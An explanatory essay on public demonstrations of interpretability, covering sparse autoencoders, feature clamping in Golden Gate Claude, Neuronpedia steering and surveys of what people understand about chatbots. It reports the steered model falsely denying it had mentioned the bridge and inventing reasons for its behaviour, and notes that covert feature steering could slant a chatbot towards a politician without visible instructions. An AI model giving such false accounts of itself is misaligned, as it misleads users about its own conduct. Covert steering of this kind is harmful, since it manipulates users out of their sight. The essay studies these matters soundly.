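# Public demonstrations of AI interpretability: from Golden Gate Claude to interactive circuit explorers

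## What the public is shown of a model's internals, and what would count as understanding it

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour through the computations inside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the goal as a complete specification of what a network computes, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, which outlines a program partly in ordinary English. Since 2024, AI laboratories and independent groups have shown the public versions of this work through chatbots with one internal concept amplified, websites where anyone can browse the parts of a model, videos, television segments and plain-language articles.

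Those outsiders include several audiences. A member of the general public may spend five minutes with a strange chatbot, while a journalist may have to write a story about it the same day. Technically curious users want to try the controls themselves. A policymaker may end up writing a rule based on what someone showed them. Evidence can settle whether any of these people come away understanding language models better or merely amused, but this requires some grasp of what the displays show and a test of understanding that a person can fail.

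### From prompt to activations

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that teaches interpretability to beginners, notes that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A language model then converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers. Any number or list of numbers that the network computes along the way is called an activation.

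Each token has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Layers also move information between tokens, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. A 300-token reply takes about 300 runs, and a chat window shows only the resulting text.

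Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Llama, and then inspect and alter its activations. Anthropic does not release Claude's parameters, so outsiders see only what Anthropic chooses to publish about Claude's internals. Understanding a model's internals is harder than getting access to them, because the residual stream at one token and one layer of a large model is thousands of unlabeled numbers.

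### Features, and how a sparse autoencoder finds them

A natural first step is to pick one neuron, meaning one number in such a list, and collect the texts that make it large, but these texts usually have nothing obvious in common. A single neuron might respond to legal citations, Korean text and recipes. The standard explanation is superposition: there are far more useful concepts than neurons, so the model represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron is part of many patterns. These overlapping patterns interfere little with each other as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

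A toy case shows the problem. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the model needs to keep track of three concepts: bridges, French and computer code. It cannot give each concept a number of its own. It can give each one a direction:

- bridges: d₁ = (1, 0)
- French: d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8)
- computer code: d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8)

The first number now goes up for bridges and down for both French and code, so anyone who studied it alone would find a neuron that reacts to three unrelated things. The directions are the sensible units to study. Researchers call a direction in a model's activations a feature if it tends to be active when a particular concept is present.

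In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns them from a great many recorded activations. It rewrites each activation x as

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ + ε

The baseline b is the same for every input. Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ(x), which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is active on this input. The last term, ε, is the error, meaning whatever the sum does not reproduce. Training penalises large errors and the use of many features at once, and the second penalty is the reason for the word "sparse".

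Back to the toy case. Let b be (1, 1), and let a French sentence about a bridge produce the activation (2.9, 2.5). The autoencoder gives strengths of 3 for bridges, 2 for French and 0 for code:

(1, 1) + 3·(1, 0) + 2·(−0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 2.6)

That leaves an error of (0.1, −0.1). Strengths of 4.2, 3 and 1 would give exactly the same total, but they would indicate computer code in a sentence that has none. The penalty on using many features favours the first answer. It reflects an assumption that few concepts are present at a time.

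Researchers can use the same sum to change an activation. If they hold the bridge feature at 10 whatever the text, the activation becomes (9.9, 2.5), and the later layers process it like text that is overwhelmingly about bridges. This is called clamping. Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic opened to the public in May 2024, was a chatbot with one clamped feature. Attribution graphs also use features, showing which ones influenced which others between a prompt and an output.

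The full-size dictionary contains millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, a short outside account of the research behind Golden Gate Claude. They included features for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium, immunology and function calls in code. Many responded to the same concept across languages and in images as well as text.

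A website that presents a model's features as a tidy list of concepts doesn't show how uncertain the feature labels are. A person or another language model writes each label after reading the texts that activate the feature, and the label can be too broad, too narrow or wrong. These websites also tend to leave out the error, the part of x that the autoencoder missed, even though the model computes with all of x.

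### Why researchers show this to outsiders

Some of the hoped-for benefits of interpretability depend on people besides researchers being able to follow it. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2022) collected 19 arguments he had heard for how the research would reduce existential risk from AI. Nanda, himself an interpretability researcher, warned that these were scattered, early thoughts and not Anthropic's official opinion. Most of the 19 concern researchers' own work, such as finding out why a model gives bad answers or checking it before release.

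Nanda wrote that if researchers could exhibit a model that seems aligned but is deceptive, it would be easier to convince sceptics and coordinate a slowdown. He added that inspecting a model before release might become an expected part of due diligence, and that regulators could write more effective rules if they, or the companies, had tools to audit models. He also borrowed an analogy from Chris Olah, a founder of the field. People who have only seen bridges made from piles of wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they notice when one is missing.

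A small discussion group rated the arguments, and the outward-facing ones did not do especially well. Empirical evidence about threats came fourth, norm-setting twelfth and regulation eighteenth. The idea that rival developers could trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems came last. These are one group's quick opinions from 2022, and Nanda told readers not to take them seriously, but they suggest that the group saw public legibility as a side benefit. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* later criticised the list at length. In retrospect, Nanda thought his basic point, that interpretability could help in many ways, still stood.

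An auditor needs a tool that is accurate about the model under inspection, but a demonstration can impress an official even if it is irrelevant to the decision at hand. Persuasion does good only if the tool reveals something true, the audience was unsure beforehand, and the audience draws the right conclusion from what it sees.

### What would count as understanding

The simplest test of understanding is whether people can predict what the model will do. Researchers could show people a display of a model's internals, then ask them how the model will respond to a new prompt, or what it will do once someone turns up a given feature. Comparing their scores with those of people who never saw the display would measure how much they learned from it. Researchers have run similar tests on image networks, though a person can do well on one by picking up a surface pattern without knowing why it holds.

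We should also ask what caused a model's answer. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal approaches to interpretability, follows the literature on causality in defining a mechanism as a causal chain from a cause to an effect, with mediators in between. A correct causal account of a model's answer therefore has to name a mediator that affected the answer.

PatchLens, a tool from Lincroft and colleagues, lets a beginner check such a claim by hand. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The learner runs a second prompt about the Eiffel Tower, takes the activation at "Tower" in layer 20, and drags it onto "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", in the same layer. Replacing that one activation is enough to change the model's prediction to "Paris".

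A test of understanding can easily set a lower standard than this. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group received a mechanistic explanation of language models and then a short comprehension check. One question was what the mechanism for understanding context is called, with "Attention" and "Excitement" among the options, which a person can answer by remembering a word. Another was how the models generate text, with copying, search engines and strict rules as wrong answers. Answering that comes closer to giving a causal account, though recognising the right sentence is still much easier than producing it.

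Understanding also includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge. A person who understands the Colosseum experiment can explain that it does not show that the information sits only at that spot, or that the same spot matters for any other pair of prompts. People who understand a subject should also be more confident on the questions they get right than on the ones they get wrong.

Data on enjoyment, perceived helpfulness, trust and visits are much easier to collect than data on understanding, but they measure other things. Greater trust is especially hard to interpret because it can be misplaced. Lincroft and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations brought people's trust in language models to an appropriate level, and others in which explanations inflated it.

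Their experiment shows that the measures can give very different results. They randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to how these models are built.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge quiz, mean out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, mean out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
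| Mental demand, median out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

Judged by activity or ease, PatchLens looks like the better teacher, but the quiz results lean towards Transformer Explainer. They are inconclusive, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. The self-ratings hardly differ, with a slight lean towards PatchLens. Participants took the quiz only once, after using the tool, so nobody knows how much either group learned. The quiz also covered only material that both tools could teach, so PatchLens users got no credit for anything they had learned about moving activations around.

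### The illusion of explanatory depth

Self-ratings of understanding have a known bias, and it is at its worst for just this kind of subject. People think they can explain how things work in more detail than they can. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, set out how they measured it:

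1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

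The ratings fell, and the drop measures the size of the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimate from the original data of 0.49 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Later experiments found the illusion in children and experts, and for subjects as different from zippers as the consequences of policy proposals. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise report that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately.

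People probably make this error partly because they confuse knowing how to use something with understanding its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker. They want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. Someone who uses a chatbot every day knows a lot about how to use it and can easily mistake that for understanding its mechanism.

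Polished explanations may make viewers more overconfident in their understanding. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when something is explained to them, as in online videos. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that belief in an authority could strengthen the illusion, because people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. An AI laboratory explaining its own model is about as authoritative a source as a viewer could find.

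Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people also lower their ratings of how well they understand something after trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon. So when people rate their understanding of chatbots lower after trying to explain one, part of the drop may reflect a general loss of confidence in what they know.

Lower confidence can also be a sign of better understanding. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students examined a model's layers through a programming notebook. Most said that their understanding had expanded, but some, the ones who had been most confident at the start, became less confident that they could explain how a model produces text. One of them, who had a computer science background, wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". The researchers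 interpreted this as recalibration, because the same students were making competent observations. A sample of 13 people from one discipline is only weak evidence, but a questionnaire with only the question "do you feel you understand better?" would have scored these students as failures.

### What people believe before anyone shows them anything

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, based on a February 2026 survey, found that 29% of Americans think first of chatbots when they hear "AI", while 8% think of robots or science fiction. But YouGov (2026) found in April that only 34% of Americans, and only 41% of those who use AI daily, could say what "LLM" stands for.

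The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked about the mechanism itself, in a poll of 2,301 American adults in August 2025. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an independent analysis of their public dataset, reports that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Asked what a chatbot does when it answers, they divided like this:

| Belief about what the chatbot is doing | Share |
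|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing the next words from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

The pollsters counted the 28% as correct. Regular users did no better, at 27%. On a separate question about how AI learns to write, a third of respondents thought programmers had written down rules.

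These beliefs affect what a demonstration can teach, because viewers may interpret it to fit what they already believe. Someone who thinks that programmers write a chatbot's rules can watch it mention the same bridge in every reply and conclude that a programmer wrote a rule about bridges. Even the correct answer in the poll, "guessing the next words", only describes the output and doesn't explain how the model's features and layers produce the guess.

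Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a newer survey from July 2026, measured both how well people think they understand AI and how much they know about it. It covered 5,154 American adults from an online panel, weighted to match the population. Fifty-nine per cent said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. When asked to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, respondents scored 48% on average, slightly below what guessing would give if those were the only two choices. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, and their average score was 49%.

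## Golden Gate Claude: one feature turned up for a day

On May 21, 2024, Anthropic published a paper about millions of features its researchers had found inside Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized commercial model. Two days later, it released a version of the model with one of those features turned up, which anyone could talk to for 24 hours. Users of claude.ai clicked a Golden Gate logo on the right side of the page and got a chatbot that steered nearly every conversation to the Golden Gate Bridge.

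Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), described some typical answers. The model would suggest spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it would write about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic wanted people to see what its interpretability work could do, and wrote that finding and altering such features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work.

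### Finding the bridge

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The larger autoencoders had many dead features, meaning features that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

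| Dictionary | Number of features | Dead features (roughly) |
|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% |

About 12 million features in the largest dictionary were active at least once in the sample. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The remaining variance, up to about a third, went into the error term.

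The bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. The reader ckodser notes in a summary, *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, that the paper doesn't explain how the researchers found it. For some other features, Templeton and colleagues looked for features that were active on one or two texts about a topic, and they may have found the bridge feature the same way.

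To check what the feature represented, the researchers took about 1,000 cases in which it was active and had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well each text matched the description "Golden Gate Bridge". When the feature was strongly active, the text was almost always about the bridge. When it was weakly active, the text was often about something related, such as another San Francisco landmark or a similar bridge.

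The reverse, that the feature is active whenever a text is about the bridge, is harder to check. As a basic test, the researchers used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every language they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the dictionary only on text.

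The researchers chose the Golden Gate Bridge feature because it was easy to interpret, and they warned that it wasn't representative. When they compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the features were clearly easier to interpret on average. But a feature could respond reliably to the bridge without affecting what the model writes, so they had to change the feature to see whether the output changed too.

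### How the clamp works

To clamp feature i, which has direction dᵢ, at a value c, Templeton and colleagues replaced its strength fᵢ(x) with c in the autoencoder's sum and left everything else alone, including the error. The unchanged terms cancel, so the new activation is

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x))·dᵢ

The later layers then ran on x′ instead of x. The researchers did this at every token of every input.

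Take the earlier toy model, in which the bridge direction is (1, 0), and give it a French sentence about bread. The bridge feature has strength 0 and the French feature has strength 2. With the same baseline and error as before, the activation is (−0.1, 2.5). Clamping the bridge feature at 10 gives

x′ = (−0.1, 2.5) + (10 − 0)·(1, 0) = (9.9, 2.5)

The French sentence about a bridge, which started with a bridge strength of 3, also ended up at (9.9, 2.5) after the same clamp, so the two sentences are now represented identically at this point in the model. The clamp adds the idea of a bridge, but it also overwrites the feature's information about whether the text mentioned one. A real model holds that information in many other places too, so it loses less of it than this two-number toy does.

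Templeton and colleagues expressed c as a multiple of the highest strength the feature reached on the autoencoder's training data, and mostly tried values between −10 and 10. They usually had to go beyond the feature's normal range to get an interesting result. They suspected this was because related features are normally active together, and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token forever.

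Anthropic's researchers clamped the bridge feature at ten times its maximum. According to a description in a Pantsbuild developers' chat log, *Ladies and gentlemen, Golden Gate Claude*, Claude normally answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was an AI model and had none, but with the feature clamped it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

The paper's less famous examples are better evidence that features do what their labels suggest. One feature was active on many kinds of programming error, such as dividing by zero or misspelling a variable, but not on a spelling mistake in ordinary English. When the researchers clamped it at three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they clamped it at minus five times its maximum, the model ignored a real bug and gave the answer the program would have produced without the bug. Another feature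 was active on functions that add numbers. When the researchers clamped it at five times its maximum and showed the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

These results are harder to explain as the model drifting off topic, because the specific wrong answer can be predicted from the feature's label. Turning the code-error feature either up or down also changed the model's behavior, whereas users of Golden Gate Claude could only see the effect of turning a feature up.

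### What Anthropic disclosed about the public version

In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had turned up the strength of the feature but gave no value for the demo. The figure of ten times the maximum comes from the paper, and the public chatbot may have used a different one.

The public version may have been milder than the one in the paper. One user asked it twice who it was, and both times it answered that it was Claude, an AI without a physical form. That differs from the paper's example, but a different question or randomness could explain it. Anthropic expected the public version to say it looked like the bridge when asked what it imagined it looked like.

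### A conversation with it

That user, riceissa, posted the whole conversation on GitHub as *golden gate claude, round 1* (2024). Of the model's 15 replies, 14 refer to the bridge. In the other, riceissa had asked how it was doing, and the model still talked about the morning fog and the wind in the Bay Area. The count exaggerates the effect of the clamp, since riceissa kept bringing up the bridge too. The replies to neutral questions are more informative. When riceissa first asked who it was, the model added that it was "particularly fascinated by the Golden Gate Bridge".

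riceissa then asked why it was obsessed. "I'm not actually obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge," it replied, in a paragraph that mentioned the bridge several more times. When riceissa asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, the model denied doing so. It claimed that its first response hadn't mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge at all and had only described views of "the iconic bridge". In fact, that response had opened by welcoming riceissa to the Golden Gate Bridge.

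To explain its behaviour, the model also said that the bridge was the first image it was using to represent San Francisco, that it had decided to be whimsical, and that it had no control over which images represented the city. The actual cause was a number that Anthropic's engineers had fixed inside the network. If Anthropic's account of the demo is right, nothing in the text the model received mentioned this clamp. The model produced its fluent but false explanation in the same way it produces any other text. I think this is the most useful part of the transcript for ordinary users, because people often ask unmodified chatbots to explain themselves.

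The overwriting in the toy example is a possible but speculative explanation for the false denial. If the bridge feature has the same value at every token, it no longer distinguishes the replies that mentioned the bridge from those that didn't. But the words themselves were still in the conversation, and chatbots without any clamp also misdescribe what they said earlier.

Next, riceissa proposed a game in which the model couldn't mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten responses. The model agreed, but mentioned the bridge in the same reply. It answered a question about how it was doing without breaking the rule, then lost on "who are you?" by referring to San Francisco landmarks and promising not to mention "the massive bridge this time". In the second round, it said the orange colour and churning fog around it were hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco, then claimed it hadn't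 mentioned San Francisco. In the third round, it included the bridge in its description of the view. When riceissa pointed this out, it gave up and said it might as well embrace the subject.

The rule clearly had some effect, because the model kept referring to it and sometimes avoided naming the bridge. But the clamp made text about the bridge more likely at every step, and the rule wasn't enough to cancel that out.

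In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison asked the model for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", to match the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included wiping away any fog, pouring the chocolate over a "bridge/brick combination" and letting it dry so that pedestrians could still walk across. The sentences are grammatical and the recipe still reads like a recipe, but it describes the pretzels as if they were a bridge.

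### Was it "a precise, surgical change"?

Anthropic called the demo "a precise, surgical change" to the activations inside the model. The company wrote that it did not ask the model to play-act, use a system prompt (hidden text that a company adds to every conversation), or fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples).

"Precise" is a fair description of the edit, because the formula changes an activation along one direction, at one layer, by a known amount. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so engineers can restore the original Claude 3 Sonnet by removing the clamp. Fine-tuning, by contrast, may alter a huge number of parameters in ways that nobody chose individually.

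Calling the edit "surgical" also suggests that it leaves the rest of the model's behavior intact, which is much harder to defend. The paper's method applies the edit to every token, including those in conversations unrelated to the bridge. At least at the paper's setting, it also pushed the feature far outside its range on ordinary text.

Moving along one direction also affects the others unless they are at right angles to it. In the toy model, the French direction is (−0.6, 0.8). A later layer could detect French by measuring how far an activation points that way, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For the sentence about bread, it would get:

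- before the clamp: (−0.1)·(−0.6) + 2.5·0.8 = 2.06
- after the clamp: 9.9·(−0.6) + 2.5·0.8 = −3.94

The engineers changed only the bridge feature, but the later layer would no longer detect any French. Directions in a real model are usually much closer to perpendicular, so each unit of clamping does less damage, but the clamp can be very large. Related features also have similar directions. Templeton and colleagues found features for particular places in San Francisco close to the bridge feature, so pushing the model towards the bridge also pushes it partly towards those places.

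The bridge feature is a product of the dictionary the autoencoder learned. The researchers acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they lacked rigorous ways to check whether features faithfully capture the model's computations. They also tried a simpler way of steering, in which they averaged the activations on a few texts with a concept, subtracted the average for texts without it and added the difference to the model's activations. They tested this in seven cases where their features had worked. It worked about as well in two and failed to steer the model usefully in five. They cautioned that with more examples, simpler methods might do as well as features or better. The bridge-filled conversations therefore show that this direction has a strong effect on the output and that the effect fits the label, but not that the autoencoder has found the model's own units of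 thought.

### What a user could check

In the chat window, a user's only evidence was the model's replies and a notice repeated throughout riceissa's transcript. The notice described the model as an experiment demonstrating "a technique from our recent interpretability research" and told users not to expect reasonable responses. It did not mention features, activations or clamping. The announcement and the paper explained these, but a user could easily skip both.

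A user could ask the ordinary Claude the same question and compare the answers. The comparison would show that Anthropic had changed something, but not what it had changed. A system prompt telling Claude to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply would also have produced the driving advice and the love story.

A model prompted to imitate Golden Gate Claude would probably have behaved differently in a long conversation. Its input would contain the instruction to talk about the bridge, so it might repeat that instruction when asked, or follow a later request to stop. I would also expect its jokes to be more coherent, with a pelican that lives on the bridge instead of one with suspension cables. The repeated failures in riceissa's game look more like the result of a fixed disturbance in the model than of an instruction to play a part.

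But this is a judgement about style, and a better prompt, such as "Bring up the bridge constantly, deny it when challenged, promise to stop and then fail", might well produce a similar transcript. No single conversation can rule that out. Users of an open-weight model could read the activations and remove the clamp themselves, but with Claude 3 Sonnet the public had to rely on Anthropic's word and the method in the paper. Although it didn't come from the conversations themselves, that evidence is decent, and outsiders have since steered open-weight models in the same general way.

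Anthropic could have made the demo a better public test by putting a steered Claude beside a prompted one, without labels, and asking users to work out which was which. It could also have offered a slider for the feature's strength, so that people could see mentions of the bridge gradually increase and the responses become incoherent at the highest settings. Even a second feature would have helped users judge whether the method works generally or only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

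### How people reacted

People mostly had fun with it. Willison called the model "absurdly fun and weird" and wrote that he would miss it. Scott Alexander called it the most fun AI news of the month in *Links for May 2024* (2024), on his widely read blog Astral Codex Ten. On the forum LessWrong, the AI commentator Zvi (2024) explained the paper in plain language in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, whose title echoes the model's most famous line.

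Alexander, describing another user's experiments, also found some moments "kind of scary" because the model seemed to have flashes of insight in which it was "realizing" (his quotation marks) that something was wrong. The model's input includes its own earlier replies, so it could comment on its strange behaviour by reading the conversation. When it told riceissa that it clearly couldn't resist mentioning the bridge, riceissa had just pointed out that it had done so. To test whether a model can detect a clamp without relying on its earlier output, researchers would have to check whether it reports the clamp before its text shows the effects.

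A blogger at UCSF NeuroAI Lab collected strange replies from Golden Gate Claude, some from their own chats and some from social media, presented them to Claude 3 Opus as a neurologist's interview with a dementia patient, and asked for a diagnosis. Opus listed confabulation, perseveration and lack of insight, and suggested a form of frontotemporal dementia. The exercise describes the replies vividly, but it isn't evidence about the state of the model, because the blogger had chosen the oddest examples and had told Opus that the patient had dementia.

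The same post raised a more practical worry, that someone could steer a model to favour a particular politician. This may be the demo's most important implication for policymakers, because a company can change how its chatbot treats a subject without retraining it or leaving any instruction in the text for a user to extract. Anthropic also prepared a two-page policy document, and Templeton and colleagues thank the company's policy team in their acknowledgements for help in writing it.

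Some of the unease was about Anthropic. In the Pantsbuild chat, where software developers were sharing the announcement, one quoted Anthropic's remark that it was starting to understand how these models work and called it "a terrifying sentence to read", presumably because the company was selling a product it had only begun to understand. That is a sensible conclusion to draw from the announcement, though people could have reached it without talking to Golden Gate Claude.

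Technically informed readers also disagreed about how much was new. One forum commenter argued that much cheaper experiments had already shown, at least as convincingly, that models have directions for abstract concepts. Another replied that it mattered to see this in a production model instead of a toy one. The demo illustrated the second point well, because people could use the edited model in the same window as the ordinary one.

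Some later accounts misdescribed the demo. Gotoki's *Claude Learns the Golden Gate* (2025), a company blog post from a year later, presented it as an insight into how AI systems can "develop personal interests". But Claude didn't learn or develop anything, since its parameters stayed the same. An earlier Gotoki post, *Claude AI Enthralls with Golden Gate Bridge Obsession* (2025), announced a live test almost ten months after Anthropic had taken the model down, and said that the developers had enhanced Claude's "parameters" for the topic. Two marketing posts can't show how common the mistake was, but they show that it persisted even though Anthropic's announcement had explicitly ruled out fine-tuning.

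The opposite error is to see steering without evidence of it. A social-media user who believed Elon Musk was slanting political discourse was pleased, because they thought they had found a real case of feature boosting "in the wild", and linked to Anthropic's announcement. The post gave no evidence of how anyone had produced the slant. A system prompt or biased training data could have had the same result, so the output alone can't show whether a feature was boosted.

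### What anyone learned

Nobody appears to have measured what users learned. Anthropic's announcement included no user count and no survey or quiz results. The surviving reactions come from people who chose to write about the demo, mostly programmers, bloggers or researchers, so they provide very little evidence about members of the general public who tried it for five minutes.

At best, a user could have learned that a language model contains something that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and that engineers can turn it up to change what the model writes. That is an improvement on believing that a chatbot looks up its answers or follows a script. But chatting with the model would not teach anyone how an autoencoder finds a feature, how the bridge feature interacts with others, or how an unmodified Claude uses it to answer a question about San Francisco.

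Users also could not learn from the demo whether the method makes AI safer. Anthropic noted that the same techniques can change the strength of features related to deception or dangerous code, and that with further research this could help make models safer. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A user could understand quite well how the demo worked and still wrongly conclude that Anthropic could now find the deception feature and switch it off.

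A short prediction test could have separated the people who understood the demo from those who only enjoyed it. After the chat, Anthropic could have asked users what the same model would do with a feature for trains and tunnels turned up. Templeton and colleagues had already turned that feature up, and the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. Anthropic could also have asked whether the model could explain its own behaviour if asked politely, and whether it would still talk about the bridge after the clamp was removed. Someone who thought Claude had been trained to love the bridge would probably have got the last question wrong.

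Among the surviving reactions, a remark by Willison (2025) comes closest to a correct transfer. In October 2025, writing about newer interpretability research that involved simple drawings of faces and animals, he wanted to see what would happen "if you jack up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge". Seventeen months after the demo, he remembered what the intervention was and could propose it as an experiment in a new setting. But he also reads interpretability papers and writes about them for a technical audience, so he might have had the same idea without trying the demo.

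## Steering tools open to anyone, and how reliable steering proved

Golden Gate Claude let the public try one feature for one day, at a strength Anthropic had chosen. Other tools let people choose the feature and the strength, and compare the result with the unmodified model. Steering looks much less reliable in these tools than it did in Golden Gate Claude, and researchers who measured it have mostly come to the same view.

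### Two tools for steering a model yourself

Neuronpedia is a website where researchers share interpretability results, and one of its pages lets anyone steer an open-weight model. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the instructions for that page, a session goes like this:

1. Choose one of the models that the site can run.
2. Choose a preset, or search for a feature by its label.
3. Set the feature's strength with a slider. A positive number adds the feature and a negative number removes it.
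4. Send a message. The unmodified model replies on the left and the steered model replies on the right.

By default, the site adds the feature's direction, multiplied by the chosen strength, to the model's activations. Anthropic instead clamped the bridge feature to a fixed value. If a feature is already active at 4, adding 8 brings it to 12, while clamping it at 8 keeps it at 8 regardless of the text. Users can also steer several features at once, upload their own direction, control how random the replies are, and share a chat through a link. The site allows 240 steering requests an hour.

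Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a demo and an API (which lets other people's software use the tool) for the same purpose. In November 2024, its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* made the commercial case for steering, arguing that a developer with ten kinds of customer could adjust a few features for each instead of maintaining ten prompts, and could make a model slightly more concise instead of just telling it to be concise. The company's showpiece was "Conscious Llama", a model with several features changed so that it would discuss consciousness at length, which the base model doesn't do.

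The post claimed that steering could do things that prompting could not. Its evidence was a chart of how reply length changed with the strength of a conciseness setting, and a screenshot of Conscious Llama. It compared neither with the results of a well-written prompt. Goodfire's engineers made Conscious Llama by picking features that make the model talk as if it were conscious, but someone might think they had uncovered a conscious model under the polite one. In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice that it had deprecated the demo and the API.

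### One session, at three strengths

David Louapre, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, set out to rebuild the Golden Gate Claude demo with an open model and a landmark closer to his home in Paris. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) begins with an ordinary search on Neuronpedia for Eiffel Tower features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model with 32 layers. The search returned candidates in every layer for which the site had features, and Louapre chose the only clear one in layer 15, near the middle of the model. The texts that activated it most strongly were all about the tower, and its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

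Then he asked the model two questions at different strengths.

| Strength | "Who are you?" | "Give me some ideas for starting a business" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is Llama, an AI model | An ordinary list, including online shops and dog walking |
| 8 | It pretends to be a large metal structure | No obvious effect, perhaps a hint of French food and culture |
| 11 | Repetitive gibberish | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

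The setting that works for the first question is too weak for the second, which needs a setting that ruins the answer to the first. A user who asked only about businesses might have tried a setting of 8 and concluded that the feature did nothing.

Above 20, the model almost always produced gibberish. Anthropic had used values of five to ten times a feature's maximum, which here would mean roughly 25 to 50, and Louapre couldn't explain why Claude had stayed coherent at such high settings.

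Geometry shows why Llama did not. Louapre found that the typical length of an activation in this model is roughly equal to the layer number, so about 15 in layer 15. If the feature's direction is at right angles to the original activation, adding 8 units of it turns the activation by about 28 degrees, since tan 28° ≈ 8/15. Adding 47.7 units, ten times the feature's maximum, turns it by more than 70 degrees. The activation then points mostly in the Eiffel Tower direction, whatever the user asked, and the later layers receive little other information.

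### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a more systematic test on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. It covers 29 features, most of them connected with social bias or politics. The researchers varied each feature's strength between −20 and 20 and gave the steered model two multiple-choice knowledge tests, MMLU (many subjects) and PubMedQA (biomedical research).

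Steering at settings between −5 and 5 did not significantly reduce the model's accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that roughly the same limits held for all 29 features. If these settings are multiples of a feature's maximum, as in the original paper by Templeton and colleagues, then the setting of 10 at which Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge was twice the upper limit.

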